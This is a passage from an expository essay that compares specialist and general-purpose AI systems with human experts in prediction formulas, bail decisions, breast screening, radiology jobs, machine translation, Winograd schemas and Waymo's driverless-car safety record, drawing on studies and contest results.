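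These results have two limits. One is that the experts weren't very good at the task. The admissions committee's judgements had a correlation of only 0.2 with how students turned out. A formula doubled that to 0.4, which still accounts for only 16% of the variation, and a dean who heard about it objected that "twice nothing is nothing". Dawes replied that the remaining 84% may not be predictable by anyone. That's a fair reply, but it also means that beating an admissions committee is a much smaller achievement than beating Kasparov.

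The other limit is that people had to do a lot of the work before the formula could be used. In one study that Dawes describes, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded what they saw, and rated how severe each case was. Their overall ratings didn't predict how long the patients would live, but a formula that used the features they had recorded did. The formula combined the evidence better than the doctors did, but it couldn't have examined the biopsies. Dawes thought experts were typically good at knowing what to look for and much worse at combining what they found.

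### The broken leg

Meehl himself gave the best-known objection to relying on formulas. Suppose a formula predicts with high confidence that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday night, and then we learn that he has just broken his leg. Anyone would drop the prediction, even though the formula doesn't account for broken legs, which are too rare to show up in the data. To see why the leg matters, we need to know about plaster casts, cinema seats and many other things that nobody would think to put in a formula.

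General knowledge should sometimes overrule the formula. But whether people do better overall when they can overrule it depends on how well they distinguish facts that justify doing so from facts that only seem to.

Dawes once saw a veterans' hospital adopt Goldberg's formula for telling psychosis from neurosis. The formula added three scores from a questionnaire, subtracted two others, and diagnosed psychosis if the result was high enough. As far as Dawes knew, nobody had ever found a clinician who did better. The hospital dropped the formula anyway because it made obvious errors. It is easy to notice when a formula misdiagnoses a patient any clinician would have diagnosed correctly, but much harder to see when it avoids a mistake a clinician would have made.

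Economists have since measured overrides directly, in a US court system where judges see an algorithm's recommendation on whether to release a defendant before trial and may ignore it. They compared each judge's results with those the algorithm alone would have achieved if it had released the same share of defendants. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The other 10% did better, apparently because they made more use of relevant facts that the algorithm didn't have.

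People can also make the opposite mistake and follow a machine that is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes an experiment in which people read mammograms much less accurately when the AI's suggestions were incorrect. In another study, faulty advice from a model misled even doctors trained to use AI. Putting a person in charge is a common answer to the broken-leg problem, and driverless car companies use a version of it, but it works only if the person knows when to step in.

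### Bail decisions in New York

After an arrest in the United States, a judge often has to decide whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The decision is supposed to depend on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained a program to make that prediction, using records of roughly 750,000 New York City defendants. The program used facts such as the current charge, criminal record and age, but not race.

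Comparing the results of the program's decisions with those of the judges' decisions runs into the same problem as the Oregon admissions data. If the program would release someone whom the judge jailed, nobody knows what that person would have done. Perhaps the judge noticed something in the courtroom that was not in the records.

One way around the problem uses the fact that some judges are stricter than others, and that the courts assign cases to them more or less at random. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80:

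1. Start with the 90 people whom the lenient judge released. We know how all of them behaved.
2. Let the program choose the ten riskiest of them to jail.
3. Compare the remaining 80 with the 80 whom the strict judge released.

The two judges saw similar defendants, so this is a fair comparison of choices about whom to jail next, and it requires no guesses about people who were in jail. The program chose better than the strict judges did.

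The study's main results come from a broader simulation in which the program decides every case. Crime would fall by up to 24.7% with the same share of defendants in jail, or the courts could jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. "Crime" here mostly means failing to turn up in court, which is what New York judges were supposed to consider, but the researchers also found reductions in every category of crime they examined, including violent crime. They found that the program could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities.

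These larger numbers depend on estimates of how jailed defendants would have behaved. They also come from a simulation, and real judges might ignore the program, as many do elsewhere. Still, the judges' extra information would have to be very good to close such a large gap, and other evidence suggests that it often isn't. According to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions?*, the economist Ashesh Rambachan estimated in a later study of New York bail decisions that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct.

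Some algorithms used in courts perform worse. COMPAS, a commercial product that US courts have consulted for more than a million defendants, uses over 130 variables. *Psychological AI*, an article on designing algorithms around findings from psychology, reports that COMPAS predicts no better than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task.

That comparison may overstate how well the online workers predict, though. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated an experiment of this kind, and people again did about as well as algorithms at predicting who would reoffend. But the participants learned after every answer whether they had been right, which judges do not. Without that feedback, the algorithms' advantage was especially large. The algorithms also did better on three other sets of data, and when both they and the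 people had more information about each defendant.

### Breast screening in Sweden

The formulas described so far use facts that someone has already put into words or numbers. A program that reads mammograms has to find the relevant features in the image itself, which only the doctors could do in the Hodgkin's study.

In ordinary Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, a trial called MASAI randomly assigned 105,934 women to this procedure or to screening with a commercial AI program, Transpara. The program gave each mammogram in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. As AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* explains, one radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

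*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported what the screening found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported the final results after two years of follow-up.

| | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
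| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers that appeared after a clear screening | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists found 29% more cancers in the AI group, with 44% fewer readings. Both groups had about the same number of false alarms, so the radiologists didn't find the extra cancers just by calling back more healthy women.

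However, finding more cancers isn't always good. Some grow so slowly that they would never have caused problems, and treating them harms patients without helping them. The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. These are often aggressive, and a better screening method should leave fewer of them.

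The researchers had decided in advance to call the AI method "non-inferior" if they could rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20% higher than the standard method's. The rate was 12% lower, at 1.55 per 1,000 women instead of 1.76, with a margin of error from 35% lower to 18% higher. So the AI method passed, but a difference this small could easily be chance. The headline of Lund University's announcement, *AI support in breast cancer screening*, includes the words "Fewer missed cancer cases", which is true of the women in the trial, but the results don't show that it is true in general.

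The share of cancers caught rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, a statistically significant increase. But the increase comes mostly from the 76 extra cancers found at screening, and nobody knows yet how many of those would ever have caused harm. Sánchez points out that none of the trial's analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

MASAI gives good evidence that a narrow program can replace a second radiologist for most scans, under real conditions and on a large scale. It doesn't show that the program could replace both radiologists, because at least one read every scan. Jessie Gommers said in ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half* that the study doesn't support replacing health professionals with AI.

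A better example of a system that works alone is one that checks photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes. Sánchez describes a trial with 900 patients in which it detected 87.2% of the cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of the people without the disease. These results met the targets set with the US regulator, and no specialist had to check the images at the point of care.

Other medical programs have done much worse once people used them outside the laboratory. Sánchez also covers a widely used program that warns hospitals of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Outside researchers found that, given one patient who would develop sepsis and one who wouldn't, the program rated the first as being at higher risk only 63% of the time, when guessing would get 50%. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, also disappointed hospitals. A narrow medical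 system can work very well, but one has to test each system where people will use it.

### Specialised tools and general-purpose models

In the studies Sánchez reviewed, specialised tools helped doctors most when the task was to find something definite in an image. For instance, one tool raised the share of colonoscopy patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) from 40.4% to 54.8%.

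GPT-4, the general-purpose model in the review, had a different task, diagnosing patients from written cases. The answer could be almost any disease, and the doctors also had to give their reasoning. Doctors who could consult GPT-4 scored 76% and those who couldn't scored 74%, which is no real difference. GPT-4 on its own scored 92%. The doctors evidently gained little from a model that was better at the task than they were, rather like the judges who override a good algorithm.

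This result comes from one trial, with a model that is now several generations old. Someone had also examined the patients and written up the findings before GPT-4 received them, so people had already done part of the work, as they had for Dawes's formulas. General-purpose models still seem likely to have the advantage in open-ended diagnosis, where the range of possible answers is too wide for a tool that looks for one disease. But we can't infer from a score on written cases whether such a model would read mammograms as well as Transpara.

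Some evidence suggests that specialisation still helps with images. SimonMed (2026), a US imaging company, took a model trained on more than 5 million chest X-rays and their reports, and trained it further on over 150,000 examinations from its own clinics. The share of lung nodules it detected rose from 62.6% to 80.8%, with somewhat more false alarms. The company announced this result itself. The original model already specialised in chest X-rays, so the gain shows the value of adapting a specialist model to local patients, not an advantage over a general-purpose model.

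For predictions from tables of facts, such as Oregon's admissions or New York's bail cases, it may not matter much in practice whether narrow methods or general-purpose models predict better. A general-purpose model that can write code can fit a regression to past cases and report the regression's predictions. The narrow method would then be making the predictions, just as Stockfish chooses the moves when a model runs it.

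### Radiologists ten years after Hinton's advice

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who later won a Nobel Prize, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, or ten at most.

The ten years have now passed, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* that the number of active US radiologists has grown by about 10% over the decade. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects radiology employment to grow by another 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations, according to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*. Gans, an economist who was there when Hinton spoke, notes that US training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology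 in 2025.

The number of radiologists is an imperfect guide to demand, because the number of training places limits it. If AI were making radiologists less useful, the first signs might be falling pay and fewer vacancies. But average pay in 2025 was between $520,000 and $571,000, depending on the survey, well above its level ten years earlier. In May 2026 there were 7,469 open positions, and about a fifth had been open for more than 60 days.

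Hinton has since said that he was speaking only about the analysis of images. His forecast looks much better if taken that way, though still too confident, since even in MASAI a radiologist read every scan. But he had used a forecast about one task to draw a conclusion about the whole job. Radiologists also advise other doctors and monitor patients, and some carry out procedures. The economist Christoph Herpfer told Quiroz-Gutierrez that when software speeds up the reading, radiologists spend more time on their other work.

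Radiologists are also responsible for the result. Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading, and it isn't clear who would be responsible if an AI missed a diagnosis. Rules like these would keep radiologists employed for some time even if a program read every scan perfectly. So the employment figures refute Hinton's advice about training, but they are weak evidence of how well AI can read scans.

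Cheaper and faster imaging can also create more work for radiologists. Their caseloads in the US rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, partly because AI tools had made scans quicker to produce. Jeff Chang, a radiologist who used to read 150 to 200 studies in a night shift, co-founded a company whose software drafts the conclusions of radiology reports. It saves a radiologist nearly an hour per shift, which can be spent reading more scans as caseloads grow.

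## Machine translation

The broken leg in Meehl's example was a rare exception to formulas that mostly worked. The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel thought exceptions like this would keep machines from translating as well as people. He had worked on machine translation full time in the early 1950s, before almost anyone else, but by 1960 he considered fully automatic, high-quality translation "just a dream".

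### "The box was in the pen"

*A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1960) bases its argument on a short story in which Little John looks for his toy box and finds it "in the pen". "Pen" can mean a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play, so a German translator has to choose between *Stift* and *Laufstall*. Anyone who knows English well picks the playpen without noticing that there was a choice.

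Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" could do the same. His reasoning went roughly like this:

1. Readers choose the playpen because they know how big things are. A toy box fits into a playpen but not into a writing pen.
2. Neither the story nor a dictionary supplies this fact.
3. Other sentences depend on other facts, so a translation machine would need a "universal encyclopedia" as well as a dictionary.
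4. Nobody can build that, so some sentences will always need a person.

He called the encyclopedia "utterly chimerical", partly because people know infinitely many facts, in a sense. Someone who knows that a room has exactly eight chairs also knows that it has more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People infer such facts when they need them, and in 1960 nobody had a serious proposal for a machine that would make the same inferences in the same situations.

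The mathematician Warren Weaver had suggested a simpler solution in 1949. He wrote that if a computer looks at enough words on either side of an ambiguous one, the meaning will become clear. Bar-Hillel replied that this is true only for intelligent readers, who bring their own knowledge to the text. Even the whole story about John doesn't help a machine that has no information about what playpens are like.

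Bar-Hillel admitted that he did not know how common such sentences were, and that a whole scientific article might contain none. But as long as they turned up sometimes, a service that promised human quality would need a person to correct the output. He also warned against measuring progress by the number of ambiguities a program had removed. A Russian sentence of twenty words might have tens of thousands of possible renderings. If a program settles all but four words, and these have three renderings each, only 3^4 = 81 are left. He expected the remaining choices to take far more effort than all the earlier ones, and a few to be impossible to settle with any amount of effort.

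Two years later, Bar-Hillel (1962) was more pessimistic, writing that even for scientific texts, the quality of fully automatic translation "will never approach that of qualified human translators". Oettinger (1963), another early researcher in the field, broadly agreed with his critique.

Bar-Hillel seems to have assumed that people would have to put the facts into the machine. He didn't discuss whether a machine could pick them up from ordinary text. His argument was an appendix to a longer survey, *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (Bar-Hillel, 1960), which has a section criticising the "overestimation of statistics".

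### The same sentence in three kinds of system

Statistics turned out to be the way forward. Around 1990, researchers at IBM began to build systems that learned from large collections of human translations. To translate an English sentence *e* into German, such a system looks for the German sentence *g* with the highest value of

P(*e* | *g*) × P(*g*)

The first factor is how likely *e* is as a translation of *g*, based on how people have translated the words before. The second is how likely *g* is to occur in German, based on which words usually follow which.

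Suppose that translators turn *Stift* into "pen" half the time, but *Laufstall* only one time in twenty, because they usually write "playpen". The first factor then favours *Stift* by ten to one. Suppose also that the second factor favours *Laufstall* by five to one, because it comes after *war im* ("was in the") five times as often as *Stift* does. The system would then wrongly choose *Stift*, which means a writing pen. If the second factor had favoured *Laufstall* by twenty to one, the system would have chosen correctly. Later systems counted short phrases as well as single words, so they could reuse a translation of "in the pen" if they had one.

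These systems can use only a few neighbouring words and mostly ignore how the things in the sentence are related. Bar-Hillel had already shown why that isn't enough. In "The pen was in the inkstand", the pen is a writing tool, but in "The inkstand was in the pen", the pen must be an enclosure. Both sentences contain the same words, so a program that relies on nearby words will choose the writing tool both times.

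Neural translation networks, which replaced phrase statistics in the main online services from about 2016, can distinguish the two sentences. The network represents each word as a list of numbers. "Pen" starts with the same list everywhere, and the network adjusts it using the other words and their positions, so "pen" gets different numbers after "the box was in the" than after "she wrote with a". The network writes the German sentence one word at a time, giving a probability to each possible next word. Training adjusts the network to make the translations that people wrote more probable.

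Such a network can also generalise. If it was trained on text about dolls and blankets in playpens, it may treat a box similarly. However, the usual systems of that time translated each sentence separately, so they could not use the earlier mention of John and his toys to interpret "pen". They also learned mostly from translated text, which rarely mentions playpens.

A large language model can use the whole story at once. It has also learned from far more text, most of which isn't translation, such as advice to parents and descriptions of playpens for sale. Some information about what goes inside what makes the next word in such text easier to predict, so the model picks it up in training, and nobody has to write the universal encyclopedia for it. The model can also use the story to override the usual pattern. If John were a spy and the box held a microfilm, *Stift* might be right.

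Bar-Hillel's own sentence is a poor test of a language model, though, because people have discussed it for over sixty years and the answer is very probably in the model's training data.

### Human parity in 2018

In March 2018 Hany Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft announced that their system had reached human parity in translating news from Chinese to English. They meant that when bilingual people scored its translations and those of professional translators, there was no statistically significant difference. The system did nothing except translate, and it combined several techniques:

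- The researchers trained a Chinese-to-English network together with an English-to-Chinese one, so that each could check the other. A good translation should turn back into something close to the original.
- A second pass revised the first draft, with the whole draft available.
- Some networks wrote the sentence from left to right and others from right to left, and training encouraged them to agree.
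- The system then chose among the candidates that the different networks produced.

The raters scored one sentence at a time. Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk soon gave the same translations to professional translators, either as single sentences or as whole articles. When judging accuracy, the translators had no significant preference between the human and machine translations of single sentences, but with whole articles they preferred the human translation in 52% of cases and the machine's in 37%. Some mistakes can't be seen in a single sentence, such as giving a company one name in the first paragraph and another in the second.

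Antonio Toral and colleagues also found that half of the Chinese test sentences had been translated from English, which is a problem because translated text tends to be simpler than text originally written in the language. On the sentences that were originally Chinese, the human translations were better than the machine's. Professional translators saw a larger gap between the two than other raters did.

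Microsoft's system matched people on isolated news sentences, which is less than the announcement suggested but far more than Bar-Hillel thought possible. The missing context was also due more to the system's design than to its narrowness. In 2020 Martin Popel and colleagues in Prague reported that their dedicated English-to-Czech system preserved the meaning of news articles better than a professional agency did, and this time the judges saw the context. The judges still found the agency's translations more fluent.

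### Specialists and general-purpose models

The best regular evidence comes from WMT, an annual conference with a translation contest. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest that used texts chosen to be difficult, including social media threads and automatic transcripts of speech. For most languages, human annotators marked the errors in each translated passage, then scored it from 0 to 100.

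Google's general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best machine system, or statistically tied for best, in 14 of 16 language pairs. Human translations reached the top group in only six of the 15 pairs that had them. The organisers ordered the human translations from professional agencies, but note that these don't get the checking that sworn or published translations do.

The table compares scores for translation out of English. The last column gives the best model that a team had trained further for translation.

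| Into | Human translator | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Best fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 82.1 | 83.8 | 88.4 |
| Ukrainian | 87.3 | 90.3 | 90.0 |
| Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 | 87.1 |
| Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 | 85.7 |
| Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 | 72.6 |
| Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | 63.2 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 60.6 | 34.6 |
| Bhojpuri | 92.6 | 94.9 | 91.1 |
| Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 | 4.8 |

Specialist models did well in languages with a lot of text to learn from. The winner in Chinese, Algharb, has only 14 billion parameters, so it is probably far smaller than Gemini. In Estonian and Icelandic, the specialist models fell well behind, and people still translated better than any machine.

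AI systems can translate well even into a language with little text to learn from. Kocmi and colleagues count Bhojpuri, a language of northern India and Nepal, among the two languages in the contest with the fewest resources, yet Gemini scored higher than the human translator. The other was Maasai, for which many systems wrote Swahili instead. The Maasai scores are hard to interpret because even the human translation got less than 10 points and the four annotators hardly agreed with one another.

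These results rely on human judges because automatic rankings can be misleading. One entry, Shy-hunyuan-MT, came first in the automatic ranking for every language pair but one, but did considerably worse in the human evaluation. Its developers had trained it on feedback from automatic judges, some closely related to those used in the ranking. In Egyptian Arabic, it came first in the automatic ranking, but human annotators gave it 3.2 points out of 100. Many systems wrote standard Arabic instead of Egyptian, a mistake that automatic measures easily miss.

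Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, tested how well automatic judges choose among translations from the 2025 contest. Given eight Chinese translations of a text, the best older measure picked the one people preferred 14% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. GPT-5.4 picked it about 20% of the time, and about 36% for Russian. Language models are therefore better judges than the older measures, but a small difference in an automatic score is still weak evidence that one translation is better than another.

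For the next contest, WMT (2026) planned to have people evaluate almost every entry, and added instructions such as keeping to a glossary or using a formal tone. LLM Reference's *Best LLM for translation* (2026) lists some of the average ranks from that human evaluation, where lower is better: 4.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 6.8 for Qwen-MT-Lumen, 8.6 for GPT-5.5 and 17.5 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. *Qwen-MT-Lumen at WMT2026* (2026) describes how Lumen's developers trained this specialist model from Qwen3, a general-purpose model with 14 billion parameters. General-purpose models have therefore taken the lead in translation, as they have in mathematics, but a small specialist can still rank between two of the best.

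Newer translation models and general-purpose models have since come out. In *Hy-MT3* (2026), Tencent's Hunyuan team compared its latest translation models with many others on the 2026 contest's texts, using two language models as judges. The largest Hy-MT3 model scored 85.6, compared with 66.5 for Microsoft's commercial translation service, 89.2 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 89.5 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Claude and GPT are general-purpose models and had time to reason before answering, which Hy-MT3 didn't. A DeepSeek model scored highest, at 92.6, but it was also one of the two judges. A third judge gave Hy-MT3 almost the same score as Claude.

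Tencent's results also suggest that specialist models can catch up in less common languages when trained on them. The previous version covered 38 languages and scored 67.8 on translation between English and 64 others. After Tencent extended the training to 102 languages, the score rose to 92.7, compared with 93.8 for GPT-6.1 Sol. However, automatic judges may be least reliable for less common languages.

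Specialist models are also much cheaper. LLM Reference lists the earlier Tencent model at $0.29 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one) and GPT-5.5 at $30. Specialist models can also do well where a text has its own terminology. FAU's *Overview of the SIGTURK 2026 Shared Task* (2026) reports that a fine-tuned model with 4 billion parameters beat GPT-5.2 at correcting whole translations in a contest in translating scientific texts from English to Turkish. The models were still well behind human experts at following the experts' terminology.

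### Winograd schemas

Pronouns cause much the same trouble as "pen". Take this pair of sentences:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too small.

"It" is the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second. A French translator needs to know which, because "it" becomes *il* for the trophy (*trophée*, masculine) and *elle* for the suitcase (*valise*, feminine). As with the toy box, the reader has to know something about how things fit into each other.

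Puzzles like this are called Winograd schemas, after the computer scientist Terry Winograd, who used one in 1972. In the early 2010s Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed a collection of them as an alternative to the Turing test. Changing one or two words reverses the answer, so they thought a program would need common sense and couldn't guess it from grammar or from which words tend to occur together. At first the machines did badly. The best entry in a 2016 competition got 58% of the pronouns right, and the prize required 90%.

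Language models then made quick progress with a simple method. Researchers replaced "it" with each candidate and used the model to calculate which sentence was more probable, the one with "because the trophy is too big" or the one with "because the suitcase is too big". In 2018 Trieu Trinh and Quoc Le got about 64% this way on the standard collection of 273 puzzles, where guessing gets 50%. The next year, Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues passed 90% with RoBERTa, a language model that they had trained further on thousands of similar puzzles. RoBERTa couldn't hold a conversation or do the range of things that people use common sense for.

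Part of this success came from flaws in the test:

- Some puzzles had giveaways. If a racing car passes a school bus because "it" was going so fast, the link between racing cars and speed is enough. Paul Trichelair and colleagues found associations of this kind in about 13% of the puzzles.
- The puzzles were on the internet, so the models' training data could contain them.
- Scoring each sentence separately is too generous. A model that always picks the trophy gets half marks, even though it has missed the point of the pair. When Yanai Elazar and colleagues required both answers to be right and controlled for giveaways, the scores of models without special training fell to around chance.

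Sakaguchi and colleagues tried to remove such giveaways by collecting about 44,000 new puzzles and filtering out those that a simple program could guess from associations. The best model at the time scored 79%, and people scored 94%. Later general-purpose models have closed much of that gap, so giveaways can't explain all of the machines' success. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Davis, Morgenstern and others accepted that machines had beaten the test, but not that they had acquired common sense. The inventors of the test learned that it was a weaker measure of common sense than they had believed only because machines passed it.

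### How much of Bar-Hillel's argument survives

One could conclude from two narrow systems that translation was never AI-complete, meaning that it never required general intelligence. Popel's system could only translate, but it preserved meaning better than a professional agency. Hy-MT3 comes close to the leading general-purpose models at a small fraction of the cost.

The best translations now come from models with very broad training, and most of the strong specialist models started out as general-purpose models. In the 2025 contest, all but one of the outside teams used a language model. NLLB, a network that Meta built specially for translation, scored 75.6 in Bhojpuri and 24.1 in Icelandic, while Gemini scored 94.9 and 77.6. NLLB is also older and small, with 3.3 billion parameters, so the difference in training may not explain the whole gap. But the results are consistent with broad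 training helping most where there is little translated text to learn from.

Bar-Hillel said that good translation takes knowledge of the world, and that no machine could have that knowledge. The first claim has held up well, but the second was wrong, because a system can get something like that knowledge from text and use it only to translate.

Bar-Hillel's view looks a little better under Chow's definition of AI-completeness, which concerns the methods rather than the finished system. Today's language models are transformers, a design that Google researchers published in 2017, originally for machine translation. Work on translation thus led to something far more general, which Deep Blue's chess chips never did. Getting from a translator to a general-purpose model still took a different kind of training, on much more text.

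Bar-Hillel's practical advice was to let the machine write a draft and have a person correct it. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) reports an automatic ranking of the 2026 entries. Corrected machine drafts came first or second in every language pair that included them, with an average rank of 1.3, compared with 13.3 for translations that people wrote from scratch. The ranking came from a language model, which may simply give higher scores to translations that stay close to the original, as corrected machine drafts tend to.

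## Driving in city traffic

Bar-Hillel thought that translation required more facts than people could ever put into a machine. In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane argued similarly that a left turn across oncoming traffic depends on so many things that nobody seemed likely to find a "set of rules" that would let a machine do what a driver does. *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) quotes this passage and points out that Google announced its self-driving Toyota Priuses only six years later.

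A simple rule for turning across traffic shows what Levy and Murnane meant. An oncoming car at 35 miles an hour covers about 51 feet a second, so if the turn takes five seconds, the nearest car should be at least 257 feet away. That rule is easy to program, but good drivers don't always follow it. They go sooner if the other car is slowing down to turn off, and they wait, however large the gap, if someone is about to step into the street they want to enter. Every exception seems to have its own exceptions. For example, the other driver may have left an indicator on by mistake.

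Levy and Murnane were probably right that nobody could write all this down. But that does not by itself keep machines from driving, because a program can learn from examples without its makers knowing the rules. People who build driverless cars often agree that the rules can't all be written down. Dmitri Dolgov, who co-leads the driverless car company Waymo, says in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* that driving has "a lot of richness that is very hard to engineer". Waymo's software therefore learns much of it from data.

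Google's Priuses still had a person behind the wheel, so they were a weak counterexample. The project later became Waymo, which opened a taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 with nobody in the driver's seat.

### How a Waymo car drives

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the car's three kinds of sensor. Cameras read signs and traffic lights. Lidar bounces laser light off objects to measure their exact positions, and radar tracks their speed, even through heavy rain or fog. The car also has a detailed map of the area, so its computer can concentrate on whatever is moving or new, such as a temporary stop sign.

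According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), three connected neural networks turn this information into a path for the car:

- The sensor fusion encoder combines the data from all the sensors and picks out the objects around the car, such as vehicles, pedestrians and traffic cones. It works very fast.
- The driving VLM (a vision-language model, which handles both images and text) looks at the camera images as a whole. It is slower, but better at interpreting unusual scenes.
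- The world decoder takes the results from both, predicts what other road users will do, and works out where the car should go.

During a left turn, the encoder might locate an oncoming van and a woman standing on the kerb. If the decoder predicts that the van will keep going or that the woman will step out, the car waits. Separate software blocks any proposed path that would break a traffic law or risk a collision.

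In early self-driving software, programmers decided what to record about each object, such as a car's speed and whether its indicator was on. Waymo's networks learn what to record during training. When the decoder's output doesn't match what happened on a real drive, training adjusts all three networks to reduce the error. If the position of a pedestrian's head helps to predict whether she will cross, the encoder can learn to record it without a programmer writing a rule to do so.

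Waymo also trains and tests the software in a simulator where other traffic reacts to the Waymo car. Simply replaying recorded traffic wouldn't be much use, because if the simulated car braked harder than the one in the recording, the car behind would drive straight through it. In the simulator, the software can learn by trial and error from situations too rare or dangerous to practise on the road. Another AI system searches the simulations and records of real trips for bad driving, and Waymo uses those examples for further training.

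Waymo's cars drive only in areas that the company has chosen and mapped. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that the service had reached 14 cities by September 2026, but it doesn't always cover a whole city. In October, Waymo (2026) gave its service area in Las Vegas as 24 square miles. Engineers class such cars as Level 4, which means the cars need no human supervision under certain conditions. Nobody has built a Level 5 car, which could drive anywhere in any conditions.

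### How much of the car is general-purpose AI

Waymo trained the driving VLM using Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, and then trained it further on driving. Waymo wanted the car to use some of what Gemini had learned about the world. For example, if a vehicle ahead is on fire but the next lane is clear, a system that only looks for free space might drive past, while the VLM can signal that turning around would be better. Waymo also uses the VLM to interpret police officers' hand signals at crash scenes.

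In research, Waymo has tried something close to letting a general-purpose model do all the driving. Its 2024 model EMMA, built on Gemini, turned camera images directly into a path for the car. Understanding AI reports that it handled complex situations much better than older systems made of separate parts. But Waymo's *Introducing EMMA* (2024) lists serious limits: the model couldn't use lidar or radar, could process only short stretches of video, and needed to run faster. Dolgov told Understanding AI that such a design makes it easy to get started but is "wildly inadequate to go to full autonomy safely and at scale".

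General-purpose models have improved a lot since then, but in August 2026 Waymo still considered vision-language models too slow for real-time control and too weak at judging where things are. This is one company's view of its own design. Its competitors Tesla and Wayve prefer a single large network, but their networks also specialise in driving.

Waymo's system as a whole is narrow in the usual sense, because its makers trained it only to drive. Like the translation models that started out as general-purpose ones, it has broad knowledge but can use it for only one task. Someone could still object that the general-purpose part handles exactly the situations for which people need general intelligence. Knowing how well the cars drove before Waymo began using Gemini would help answer that objection.

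### The IIHS crash study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers, published a comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers in July 2026. The main difficulty was that driverless car companies and human drivers report different incidents. Until 2025, the companies had to tell the government about trivial incidents, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park. People don't report even all their serious crashes. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) estimates that around half of crashes are never reported to the police.

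*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) uses 1,692 company reports from July 2021 to December 2024. Without duplicates, these described 977 incidents. The researchers excluded incidents that happened off public roads, those where a person was driving, those that weren't really crashes, and two with no usable description. They then read the descriptions of the remaining 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 159 crashes, of which 64 involved a Waymo car with no human driver.

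Waymo's cars had driven 49.957 million miles without a driver in that time. In the same cities, people had been involved in 901,525 police-reported crashes over about 222 billion miles, not counting freeways, which the driverless cars didn't use at the time. The rates per million miles are:

- Waymo: 64 / 49.957 = 1.28
- People: 901,525 / 221,992 = 4.06

Waymo's rate is therefore 1 − 1.28/4.06 = 68% lower. The margin of error runs from 60% to 75%.

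| City | Waymo's miles (millions) | Waymo's crashes | Waymo's rate | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |

The Austin figure means very little because it comes from only two crashes. With one fewer, Waymo's rate there would have been 48% lower than the human rate. San Francisco matters more, because Waymo drove 16 million miles there and its advantage was only half as large as in Phoenix. The advantage may be smaller partly because the human figures for San Francisco also cover Oakland and other surrounding areas where Waymo didn't operate, and where driving may be easier.

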